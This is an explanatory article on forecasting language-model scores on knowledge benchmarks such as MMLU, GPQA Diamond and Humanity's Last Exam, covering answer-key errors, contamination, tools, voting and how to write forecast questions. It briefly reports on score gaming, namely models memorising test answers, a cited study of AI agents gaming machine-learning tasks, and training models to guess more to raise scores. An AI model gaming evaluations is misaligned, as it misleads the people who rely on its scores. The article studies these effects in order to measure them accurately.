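# Forecasting how much easy improvement remains for language models on knowledge benchmarks

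## What knowledge benchmarks measure and what counts as an easy gain

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Researchers use it to measure what a language model, a program that learns to predict text, knows about the world or an academic subject. Developers tend to report scores on the same few benchmarks when they release a model, so forecasters have a record going back to 2020 from which they try to predict future scores. One way to do this is to estimate how much easy improvement remains by asking which methods already exist, how many points each would add, and whether anyone will use them before the forecast date.

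In July 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at UC Berkeley, forecast the next year's best scores on two benchmarks that Steinhardt had helped create. These were MATH, a set of hard high-school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. For each, Steinhardt's research group listed the remaining "low-hanging fruit" and guessed how much it would raise the score.

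### Four tests

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Many of the questions come from practice exams that anyone can find online. One easy item is to count the numbers in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76 because both ends count, but someone who just subtracts would choose 75. Harder items include questions from medical licensing exams. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess, while crowd workers without special training got 34.5%.

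GPQA Diamond is much smaller and much harder. It has 198 graduate-level science questions, again with four options, written to be "Google-proof". According to *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from the independent model tester Artificial Analysis, experts with PhDs answer 65% correctly, and skilled non-experts answer 34% correctly even with web access.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was created out of concern that models had outgrown tests like these. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, collected 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, using a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, and only questions the models failed went on to human reviewers, about 13,000 out of more than 70,000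 attempts. Phan and colleagues point out that this filter partly explains the low scores at launch, and they warn against reading much into small changes near zero. A newer offshoot, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, which Artificial Analysis (2026) describes as evenly split between reasoning and knowledge.

SimpleQA is the purest test of recall in this group. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced its 4,326 short questions, each with one indisputable answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The questions aren't multiple choice and usually require no reasoning, so a model generally has to know the fact to answer correctly.

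The other tests mix recall with reasoning, which matters for forecasting because different methods improve the two. Hendrycks and colleagues found an example of the difference in GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020. It could state the order of operations in arithmetic but completed (1 + 1) × 2 with 3. More text about arithmetic would not obviously have fixed this error.

### How answers become a score

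The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. To test GPT-3 on MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues used a prompt that named the subject, gave up to five sample questions with their answers, and ended with the real question and the word "Answer:". The model's choice was whichever of A, B, C and D it assigned the highest probability as the next piece of text. Including sample questions in the prompt is called few-shot prompting. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, stresses that the examples don't change the model itself. They only make it clearer what kind of text should come next.

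Multiple choice hands out free points. A model that knows a share *k* of the answers and picks blindly among *n* options on the rest will score, on average,

s = k + (1 − k)/n, so that k = (s − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n).

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU. With four options, the formula gives k ≈ 25%, an estimate that the model knew about a quarter of the answers. The same correction lowers the non-experts' score on GPQA Diamond from 34% to 12%. The formula is crude, since someone who can rule out two options will guess right half the time without knowing the answer, but it shows why the scale on a four-option test effectively starts at 25%. Guessing matters much less on HLE, where only 24% of the questions are multiple choice and those have at least five options, so blind guessing earns at most about five points.

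A different complication with SimpleQA is that a model may decline to answer. Wei and colleagues grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o declined only 1.0% of the questions and got 38.2% of the whole set right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35.0% and got 28.9% right, but it was right more often when it did answer (44.5% against 38.0%). Some of the gap in plain accuracy therefore reflects willingness to guess. A developer could raise a model's score by training it to guess more often, without teaching it any new facts.

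### How a model is built

Developers can look for gains in pretraining, post-training and inference. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. The model gains most of its knowledge at this stage. Post-training then shapes how it answers. Developers may train it further on examples of instructions carried out well, or use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to well-graded answers. At inference, when the model is used, its parameters are fixed, but the score still depends on the prompt, how much reasoning the model writes before answering, how many answers the tester samples, and whether the model has tools such as web search.

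The first MMLU results already contained a gain from every stage:

- **Pretraining.** GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters scored 26.0%, barely above chance. The version with 175 billion scored 43.9%.
- **Post-training.** UnifiedQA, a model with only 11 billion parameters that other researchers had trained further on question-answering data, reached 48.9%. It grew out of a different base model, so the comparison is not a clean one.
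- **Use.** Without sample questions in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored about 37.7%. The samples were worth six points.

The six-point gain from prompting required only a few hundred extra words per question, while the eighteen-point gain from size required a model thirteen times as large.

### Scores then and now

Scores have risen fastest on HLE. The best model on the full set scored 8.0% at launch. In December 2025 the highest score in Buntz's *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) was 41.0%. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 53.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. The top score on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard maintained by Scale Labs, one of HLE's makers, is 54.8%, plus or minus about two points. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report,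 lists HLE-Diamond scores of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 37% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top open-weight model in the same ranking.

| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Latest best score | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.9%, UnifiedQA, September 2020 (launch) | over 90%, several models, January 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues; Phan and colleagues |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.8%, Gemini 3 Deep Think, December 2025 | 96.3%, GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 | Buntz; Artificial Analysis |
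| HLE | 8.0%, o1, January 2025 (launch) | 54.8%, top entry on the Scale Labs leaderboard, autumn 2026 | Phan and colleagues; Scale Labs |
| HLE-Diamond | – | 68%, Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026 | IT之家 |

SimpleQA has no row because its launch scores aren't directly comparable with some later ones. The best score at launch was 42.7%, from OpenAI's o1-preview. Some later evaluations, including the one in *Thomson* (2026), use SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned version with 1,000 questions, and report an F-score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over the attempted ones.

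### Headroom and easy gains

The state of the art is the best score reported by a given date under the rules of the forecast. The ceiling is the score that a fully knowledgeable model would get, which is often below 100% because answer keys contain errors. Headroom is the gap between the two. It limits how much scores can rise but is very little help in predicting how much they will rise by next June.

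A forecaster needs to estimate the easy gains, which are the improvements that known methods could deliver by the forecast date at a cost some developer is likely to pay. A method is known if someone has already shown that it works on the benchmark or a very similar one, so future breakthroughs don't count. In 2020, few-shot prompting qualified, but a hoped-for architecture that never forgets a fact would not have.

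The cost condition depends on what developers are willing to spend as much as on the price. IT之家 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of nine tests, when it moves from its lowest effort setting to its highest, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. Ten dollars per task is a trivial expense for a laboratory that wants a good score on launch day, but no developer will train a model ten times as large just to raise a benchmark score.

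A method can work and still not raise the record score by the forecast's deadline, because the training run finishes a month late or because nobody runs the test. For older benchmarks, it is a real possibility that nobody will run the test. Artificial Analysis replaced the original HLE with HLE-Diamond when it rebuilt its index in October 2026, and each such replacement gives developers one less reason to publish a score on the old questions.

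SimpleQA had large headroom at its launch but few easy gains. The best model scored 42.7%, and Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty, which left more than 50 points to gain. Training models to reason at length before answering, then a popular method, did little for recall. GPT-4o-mini scored 8.6% and the small reasoning model o1-mini 8.1%, while among the larger models o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 4.5 points. Size made far more difference. Scores in Anthropic's Claude 3 family ranged from 5.1% for Haiku, the smallest, to 23.5% for Opus, the largest. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis has since found the same pattern on AA-Omniscience, its own test of factual recall, where accuracy among open-weight models tracks their size closely. No prompt can draw out a fact that the model never stored, and storing more facts has mostly meant building a bigger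 model. If the rules allow web search, large gains become easy, because the question writers had to link a page that supported each answer.

GPQA Diamond was the reverse case at the end of 2025, with little room left for improvement but a good part of it easy to gain. The best score was 93.8%, so at most 6.2 points remained. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) was calling the test "clearly saturated", meaning that scores had bunched up near the ceiling. But developers were going to release stronger general-purpose models in 2026 regardless of interest in GPQA, and by October the best score was 96.3%, which closed two-fifths of the gap to 100%. That gain is about five questions, few enough that luck may account for some of them.

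## Fixing which score is forecast and which gains count

Claude Fable 5 scored 53%, 59% or 64.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, depending on the rules. Artificial Analysis measured 53%. Anthropic's own benchmark table, which Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* reproduces, gives 59%, and Anthropic's result with tools is 64.5%. The spread is over 11 points, about as much as the best score rose between December 2025 and June 2026. A forecaster who judges the technology correctly but has the wrong score in mind can therefore be off by half a year's progress.

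### Tools

A tool is anything outside the model that it can use while answering, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. On the 2,500 questions of Phan and colleagues, Anthropic's earlier Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution, a gain of 7.9 points. The model behind Fable 5, which Anthropic also offers with fewer safeguards as Claude Mythos 5, gained 5.5 points, from 59.0% to 64.5%. The newer model therefore led by 2.2 points without tools but trailed by 0.2 points with them.

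Web search also lets a model find online discussions of the HLE questions themselves. For the Mythos Preview run, Anthropic blocked sites known to host such discussions, had another model read the transcripts for leaked answers, and re-graded confirmed cases as wrong. Phan and colleagues had already had a person check the questions that a model failed without search but passed with it, and dropped those whose answers were easy to find.

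Tools can matter far more than this. Fable 5 passed 29.8% of GDP.pdf, a test of 100 practical requests about PDF documents, unaided. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that the figure rises to 72.7% with an internal harness (software that wraps the model and manages its work) and 87.6% with Python tools. A forecast question therefore needs a list of the allowed tools, because "tools allowed" is too vague.

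The best-documented argument about tools concerns MATH, the high-school mathematics benchmark from Steinhardt's 2022 forecast. Steinhardt was forecasting the highest score that anyone would credibly report by 30 June 2023. Models could write out their working, and developers could train them on anything except the test set. The highest score by the deadline was 69.6%. That August, a paper reported 84.3% from GPT-4 with a code interpreter, which let the model write and run short programs while solving a problem. A matching question for June 2024 was still open, and Steinhardt's median forecast for it was 80.7%. If the new score counted, it had exceeded that forecast ten months before the deadline.

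One of MATH's creators argued that a MATH score achieved by running code didn't count. Some competition problems have a whole number below 1,000 as their answer, so a script can often try every possibility, and the score then mostly shows that the model can write a simple script. Many of the problems come from contests that ban calculators, and the human volunteers used for comparison also worked without them. The same person did not object to calculators on MMLU, since many of the exams it draws on allow them.

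Other commenters pointed out that the live question contained no such ban. The ban appeared only in a comment from early 2022 under a related question. One commenter also argued that a calculator running on the same hardware as the model is hardly an outside aid. The creator replied that exams ban calculators but allow mental arithmetic.

I think the question's creator was right about what MATH should measure, but that doesn't determine how the question should have resolved. Forecasters who had read only the question's text had no reason to rule out a code interpreter.

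### Versions, votes and refusals

HLE has several versions. The first public set had 2,700 questions, and Phan and colleagues finalised it at 2,500 in April 2025, which barely changed scores. HLE-Rolling, a separate version that its maintainers keep correcting, differs more because its September 2026 release also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private reserve. A forecaster who writes only "HLE" could have the forecast resolved on a harder test than the one they looked at.

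The rules must also set how many attempts a model gets. A majority vote over many sampled answers added almost 17 points to the MATH score of Minerva, Google's 2022 mathematics model. A tester who repeats the whole exam can report the average score or the best one, and Anthropic averaged five runs for Mythos 5. Some products sample several answers internally and return one, and a rule against voting may or may not cover them.

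Refusals are a newer complication. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an account of independent tests of Fable 5, reports that the model refused 9% of HLE's questions and that its rank fell sharply on tests that scored refusals as failures. On HLE, Artificial Analysis let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions, as Anthropic's own product does. Opus 4.8 gets about 46% of HLE right, so if the refused questions were of average difficulty, marking them all wrong would have lowered Fable 5's score by about four points.

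### Who reports the score

Developers choose their own test settings and benefit from high scores. Epoch AI checked whether this inflates the scores they report on GPQA Diamond by running the test itself on eight leading models from 2023 to 2025, one per developer.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Standard error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
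| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each difference by its standard error and found none statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.32). It concluded that systematic overstatement is rare, but the test could only have detected differences larger than roughly four to six points. Mistral published no GPQA score of its own, so that row uses a third party's figure that the company endorsed. The other seven reported scores averaged 1.1 points above Epoch AI's, a small gap that could still decide a forecasting question about whether any model will pass 95%.

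On HLE the gap is wider. Anthropic's 59.0% for Fable 5 is 5.7 points above the 53.3% from Artificial Analysis. The substitute answers from Opus 4.8 probably explain only about one of those points, because they affected 9% of the questions and Opus 4.8 isn't that much weaker than Fable 5. Anthropic's score for Opus 4.8 is also higher, at 49.8%, than the roughly 46% implied by the seven-point lead that The Decoder reported for Fable 5. So most of the difference must come from how the two testers ran or graded the exam. A forecaster who extrapolates from independent scores but is judged against a developer's score will tend to guess too low.

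### Unreleased models and unpublished runs

Steinhardt's rules accepted models that nobody outside the developer could use, if the result appeared in a paper or an official announcement. Counting these models can bring forward the date of a qualifying score by months. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that Anthropic had a newer internal model when it released Mythos 5.2, and that the outside evaluator METR had tested an early version of the Mythos 5.2 generation that was stronger at AI research than the released version.

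An internal model raises the record only if its developer publishes a score. One competitor in two forecasting tournaments skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result for many months before it became public and counted toward the record.

The same applies to methods. By mid-2023, people had shown several prompting improvements that looked likely to raise GPT-4's MMLU score, but nobody had formally documented a full run, so the official figure stayed at 86.4%. Reporting lag is this delay between a gain becoming possible and someone publishing it.

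Lag can be very short at a major launch, but it can also be open-ended. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Artificial Analysis worked with Anthropic to test Claude Opus 5 before its release. In contrast, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a family of abstract reasoning tests, declined to give Fable 5 its private questions because Anthropic's terms would have let the company retain them. Anthropic also suspended access to Fable 5 at one point, so anyone who hadn't tested it had to wait. Price is a smaller obstacle, since an HLE run on Fable 5 cost only about $2,200.

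A forecaster can account for lag by estimating how likely each gain is to be published in time. If a prompting method would add three points and there is a one-in-three chance that someone publishes an eligible run in time, the method adds one point to the expected score. The actual gain will be either three points or zero, so this uncertainty also widens the forecast's range.

### Contamination

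Some gains that satisfy every rule still reflect little new knowledge. A familiar example is contamination, where a model's training data includes benchmark questions or answers. A model that has memorised the answers will score well without understanding the subject.

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for text that matches the test. A paraphrased question won't match, and a dataset built from the benchmark may not either, according to *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of how AI agents game machine-learning tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, then near-duplicates, then tasks with the same meaning. That is practical for 1,535 tasks but would be a huge job for a whole pretraining corpus. Even revised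 benchmarks are often released without such a search. According to *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025), neither MMLU-Pro, a harder MMLU with ten options per question, nor the corrected MMLU-Redux came with a systematic check for overlap with pretraining data.

Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour. One method uses the order of the answer options. Four options have 24 possible orders, and a model that has memorised a question may assign one of them a far higher probability than the rest. In *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 500 MMLU questions and then tried to pick those out from 500 others. The detector was right 80% of the time after ten passes through the questions, but only 51% of the time,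 about chance, after a single pass. If such a detector finds no sign of memorisation, that is therefore weak evidence that the model was never trained on the test.

Private questions give a better check, since a model that has memorised the public set should do worse on unseen questions of equal difficulty. HLE has a private set, but Phan and colleagues don't publish scores on it.

Contamination matters less when forecasting the published record, because a contaminated score still counts unless someone proves the contamination before the question resolves and the rules exclude such scores.

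### Training on the test task

A developer can also raise a score without using any test questions, by training the model on the same kind of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. Some developers mix question-and-answer data into pretraining. Others choose the pretraining mixture that gives the best benchmark scores, which has a similar effect even if they add no question-and-answer data.

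To measure the effect, they took 56 base models (models without post-training) of 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them by whether training took place before or after November 2023, around when reports of such practices became common. They then fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε.

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, r is the chance score, and ε is noise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. On MMLU that lead was 7.3 points.

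Then they trained every model on the same 100,000 or so multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and tested them all again. Older models improved a lot, some by more than ten points from chance level, while newer ones improved little. The newer models were now about half a point ahead or behind on MMLU, depending on the training settings, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, their lead fell from 6.3 points to 0.1.

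Contamination could also have produced the original lead, if newer models had seen more of MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this with ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. It is usually scored by comparing the probability the model assigns to each full answer, without showing it a list of options. Newer models led by only 0.1 points under that procedure, but by 12 points when the same questions had lettered options, as in MMLU. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats. Removing the lettered options from MMLU cut the newer models' lead there to 0.8 points, so they had mostly become better at multiple choice.

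*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) supports the idea that knowing a fact is partly separate from being able to use it in a given format. One model in the study became competent at completing factual sentences after 70,000 training steps, at multiple choice after 99,000, and at picking out a false option only after 868,000.

The adjustment worked less well on some other tests. On MMLU-Pro, the newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 points to 2.4 and remained significant, perhaps because most of the practice questions had four options rather than MMLU-Pro's ten. On GPQA, the lead fell from 1.4 points to 0.2, but these models scored so close to chance that there was little lead to explain.

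Later work mostly supports the finding but raises doubts about the adjustment. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the approach to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, training each model on each benchmark's practice set. Average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings of the models rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means identical order. Two of the three researchers had worked on the original study, so this isn't an independent replication.

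Wang and Heckel (2026), who are independent, object in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the result depends on the practice data. On a set of 500 MATH problems, one model's score varied by more than 16 points with the choice of practice dataset. They also object that MMLU's practice set is largely reading comprehension. That may strengthen the original argument, since older models can hardly have caught up by learning MMLU's facts from reading-comprehension exercises.

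Wang and Heckel instead train each model on one solved example and then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding it for agreeing with its own majority vote. Before this training, specialised versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model led the base version by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the average lead almost vanished, but models that had learned from a stronger model's outputs stayed ahead, so some of the gains were real. The method also makes forecast questions harder to write, because many rules against "training on the test set" don't make clear whether a model may train on the questions without the answers.

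These results are consistent with real progress on MMLU. The comparison holds compute fixed, and models with more compute still scored much higher after the adjustment. It also covers models only up to 70 billion parameters and mid-2024, so it doesn't show how much of today's leading scores comes from practice.

The gain from practice appears to run out. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous biology from training data, gives a small example. Researchers trained their finished models on nearly 100,000 further multiple-choice documents and found inconsistent effects on general benchmarks, most of them slightly negative. They attributed this to earlier training having already covered the format.

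Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found a compatible pattern in a much larger collection of open-weight models, most of them already post-trained. From mid-2024 to March 2025, the GPQA and MMLU-Pro scores attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute stayed roughly constant, while those in mathematics kept rising. A forecaster shouldn't expect the format gain again on four-option tests, but it may still be the easiest gain available on a benchmark with an unfamiliar format.

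Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a gain comes from better reasoning or from training on similar tests. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unstated rules, up from the previous record of 7.8%. The test's makers credit better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public. On a private set of similar games, it beat its predecessor by much less. That fits training on the genre, as the private test's creator says, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm it.

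A forecast of the record score should include such gains. But anyone who wants to judge how much models know should use a different measurement, such as scores on private questions or scores after all models have had equal preparation.

### Writing the question

A forecast question is ready when its text answers all of these:

- Which set of questions is it about, and what happens if the makers correct or replace it?
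- What is the deadline, and does it apply to the test run or to its publication?
- Whose scores count, and which one wins if two sources disagree?
- Which tools may the model use?
- Does it get one answer or a vote, and does the average or the best run count?
- How does the grader treat refusals and answers from a substitute model?
- Do restricted and internal models qualify?
- Does training on test questions, with or without answers, disqualify a model? What about similar questions?
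- Who decides unclear cases?

Here is an example for HLE:

> **What will be the highest accuracy without tools on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) on 30 June 2027?** The question resolves to the highest eligible accuracy on the Scale Labs leaderboard at 23:59 UTC that day, ignoring the margin of error. If the leaderboard is offline, the last copy archived before then is used. Only scores on the full set of 2,500 public questions finalised on 3 April 2025 count, which excludes HLE-Rolling, HLE-Diamond and partial sets. A model may reason at any length but may not use search, code execution or any other outside tool, and it must return one answer per question. The product may sample several answers internally, but the tester may not add a vote among answers. If the product automatically passes a refused question to another model, that model's answer counts. Other refusals count as wrong. Restricted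 and unreleased models qualify if they appear on the leaderboard. Developers may train on similar questions, but a score does not count if the developer or Scale Labs confirms by the deadline that the model was trained on HLE's public questions, with or without their answers. The question's author will settle unclear cases within 14 days and publish the reasons. The top score in autumn 2026 was 54.8%, plus or minus 1.9 points.

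If the question allowed tools and developers' own figures, the starting score would be at least ten points higher. Using one leaderboard avoids most arguments about settings, but forecasters then have to account for reporting lag, because a better model won't count if Scale Labs hasn't tested it by June.

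## Estimating the highest score a benchmark allows

The top score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is 54.8%, and models can probably gain another 17 to 30 points rather than the full 45. Many of HLE's official answers are wrong, and a model that answers one of those questions correctly gets no credit. MMLU has the same problem on a smaller scale, so a forecaster should estimate the highest score a benchmark allows before estimating how fast models will approach it.

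### The ceiling formula

Suppose a share *r* of the questions is flawed, because the key is wrong, the question is unclear or more than one option is correct. Let *m* be the chance that a fully knowledgeable model still gives the key's answer to a flawed question. The model gets every sound question right and a share *m* of the flawed ones, so its score is

C = (1 − r) + r·m = 1 − r(1 − m).

The best estimate of *r* for MMLU is 6.49%. If a fully knowledgeable model never matches the key on a flawed question, the ceiling is 93.5%. If it matches the key as often as random guessing among four options, *m* is 0.25 and the ceiling is 95.1%. GPT-4's official score of 86.4% therefore left 7 to 9 points of headroom. Between a third and a half of the 13.6 points separating that score from 100% were unattainable.

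The right value of *m* depends on what is wrong with the questions. When the answer key has the wrong option, a fully knowledgeable model picks the correct option and never matches the key, so *m* is 0. When two options are equally correct, the model matches the key about half the time, so *m* is about 0.5. When the question leaves out some context, the model may well guess what the question writer meant, and *m* could be close to 1.

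### How reviewers found the errors in MMLU

The 6.49% comes from *Are We Done with MMLU?* by Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), who drew 100 questions at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Fourteen experts re-annotated all 5,700. They checked whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether that option matched the answer key. Where they could, they traced the question back to its source. The re-annotated questions form a dataset called MMLU-Redux.

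More than 9% of the sampled questions had an error. The estimate for the whole benchmark is lower because the sample weighted every subject equally, while MMLU has many more questions in some subjects than in others.

Virology was by far the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the sampled questions. The answer key was wrong in 33% of the sample, the question was unclear in 14%, and more than one option was correct in 4%. One faulty question involves sending the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. In college chemistry, parsing errors turned part of some questions into option A and dropped the real option D. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.

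Virology also gives a rough measurement of *m*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on all the virology questions and 91% on those without errors. The questions without errors are 43% of the sample, so they contributed about 39 of the 60 points. The other 21 must have come from the flawed 57%, which makes *m* about 0.37 and virology's ceiling about 64%. The model's score was therefore only about four points below the ceiling. If *m* were the same across all of MMLU, the benchmark's ceiling would be 95.9%.

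The error counts depend on judgement. Three annotators reviewed five of the most error-ridden subjects, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect. Kappa for whether a question had an error was 1.0 in formal logic but 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. Virology's true error rate could easily be several points higher or lower, though a single subject has very little effect on the overall ceiling.

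### How many of HLE's questions are flawed

HLE has a far higher error rate than MMLU, probably in part because its selection process kept questions that models failed, and models almost always fail a question whose answer key is wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempted questions had wrong keys, nearly all of those 3,500 would have passed this filter, making up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers.

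Reviewers and the public caught some of these errors. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), the makers ran a bug bounty until March 2025 and removed every correctly flagged error. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough check of what remained. Its team, from Alibaba, which also develops the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions in two stages.

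In the first stage, outside specialists judged each question and its answer, and several leading models attempted it eight times to flag suspicious answers in the key. Internal experts then made the final decisions and passed 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two independent expert teams proposed repairs to questions that looked fixable, and another expert chose or combined their versions, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are labelled uncertain. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected benchmark.

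Counting all 1,143 revised questions as wrong keys in the formula gives a ceiling that is too low. It makes *r* 45.7% and the ceiling 54.3% if *m* is 0, but Anthropic has since reported 59.0% for Claude Fable 5 without tools.

Many revisions to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) changed only the rationale, the written explanation of the answer that comes with each question. Graders compare a model's answer with the key and ignore the rationale, so these revisions can't affect a score.

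Zhai and colleagues don't say how many revisions changed the question or the answer, but we can estimate the share of questions changed this way from their results. They report each model's gain on the whole benchmark and its gain on just the changed questions. Since the other questions stayed the same, the first gain should equal the second multiplied by the share of questions that changed. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on the changed questions, which gives a share of 26%. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

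These results cover only questions without images, and Artificial Analysis counts 2,158 of those in HLE. So about 560 text questions changed in a way that could affect scores. If the image questions needed such changes at the same rate, the total would be about 650, and the other revisions, nearly 500 of the 1,143, would have changed only the rationale.

The next step is to estimate *m* for the changed questions. Models matched the original keys on 8% to 20% of them, but *m* could be higher for a fully knowledgeable model, because today's models also miss questions they don't know enough to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 got 20% right in the original versions and 50% in the corrected ones. If it also solves half of the questions whose original key a knowledgeable model could still match, those questions would be 40% of the changed ones, and *m* for a fully knowledgeable model would be 0.4. This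 is plausible because some of the edits were small. In computer science, for instance, 95% of the defects in question texts concerned notation, formatting or terminology.

| Questions counted as flawed | r | m | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All revised and all uncertain questions | 73% | 0 | 27% |
| All revised questions | 46% | 0 | 54% |
| Changed question or answer, plus a quarter of the uncertain questions | 33% | 0.16 | 72% |
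| Changed question or answer | 26% | 0.2 | 79% |
| Changed question or answer | 26% | 0.4 | 84% |

Published scores already exceed the ceilings in the top two rows. The other three rows give a working range of 72% to 84%, which is 17 to 30 points above the current record. Claude Mythos Preview's score of 64.7% with tools is also below that range.

The ceiling assumes that no knowledgeable model can match the answer key on a quarter of the uncertain questions, which is a guess. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and they sent questions from fields where correctness is harder to establish to the uncertain group. Many of those questions may be good. Each further tenth of the uncertain group that no knowledgeable model can match would lower the ceiling by 2.8 points.

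The 26% estimate may also be too high. Models took part in the repairs, and the one that proposed corrections could see earlier models' answers. If this biased the new keys towards answers that models tend to give, some of the original keys may have been right. GPT-5.2 scored better on the repaired questions (52%) than on the corrected benchmark as a whole (43%), which is consistent with such a bias. But the selection process could also explain the gap, since a wrong key could have let an easy question through the filter. An earlier audit by Andrew White of FutureHouse, which Zhai and colleagues cite, judged about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong, so an error rate far below 26% is unlikely, at least in those two fields.

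HLE-Diamond, the 1,000-question offshoot, needs its own estimate rather than one based on the original HLE's error rate. Claude Opus 5.5's 68% shows that the ceiling can't be much lower than that, but the score could be higher than on the original because the answer keys are cleaner, the questions are easier or the model is better. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* states that models able to read images also get image questions, so HLE-Diamond isn't a text-only test.

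When a benchmark has not been audited, a forecaster can pay specialists to recheck a random sample of its questions. If a fifth of the questions are flawed, the estimate of that share from a sample of 100 will have a standard error of four percentage points. That would be enough to rule out the worst mistakes in the table.

### When scores pass an audited ceiling

The formula estimates the score of a model that knows everything and answers honestly, but a real model can score higher. When one does, the audit is the first thing to check, as the 54% ceiling for HLE showed.

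Models may also share the key's mistakes or assumptions, because they learn from many of the same textbooks as the question writers. For example, MMLU's professional law questions often don't name a jurisdiction. This is a flaw, but a model that assumes American law will usually match the key, so *m* is high for a harmless reason.

The answers may also have leaked into the training data. Gema and colleagues found that on professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on flawed questions as on sound ones, or better, and they suggest memorisation as a possible cause. This is limited evidence of memorisation, because models could match a flawed key without having seen it. On the law questions, they could do so by assuming American law. In one formal logic question, the key accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C and rejects the equivalent F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, so a model that guesses between the two can match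 the key half the time.

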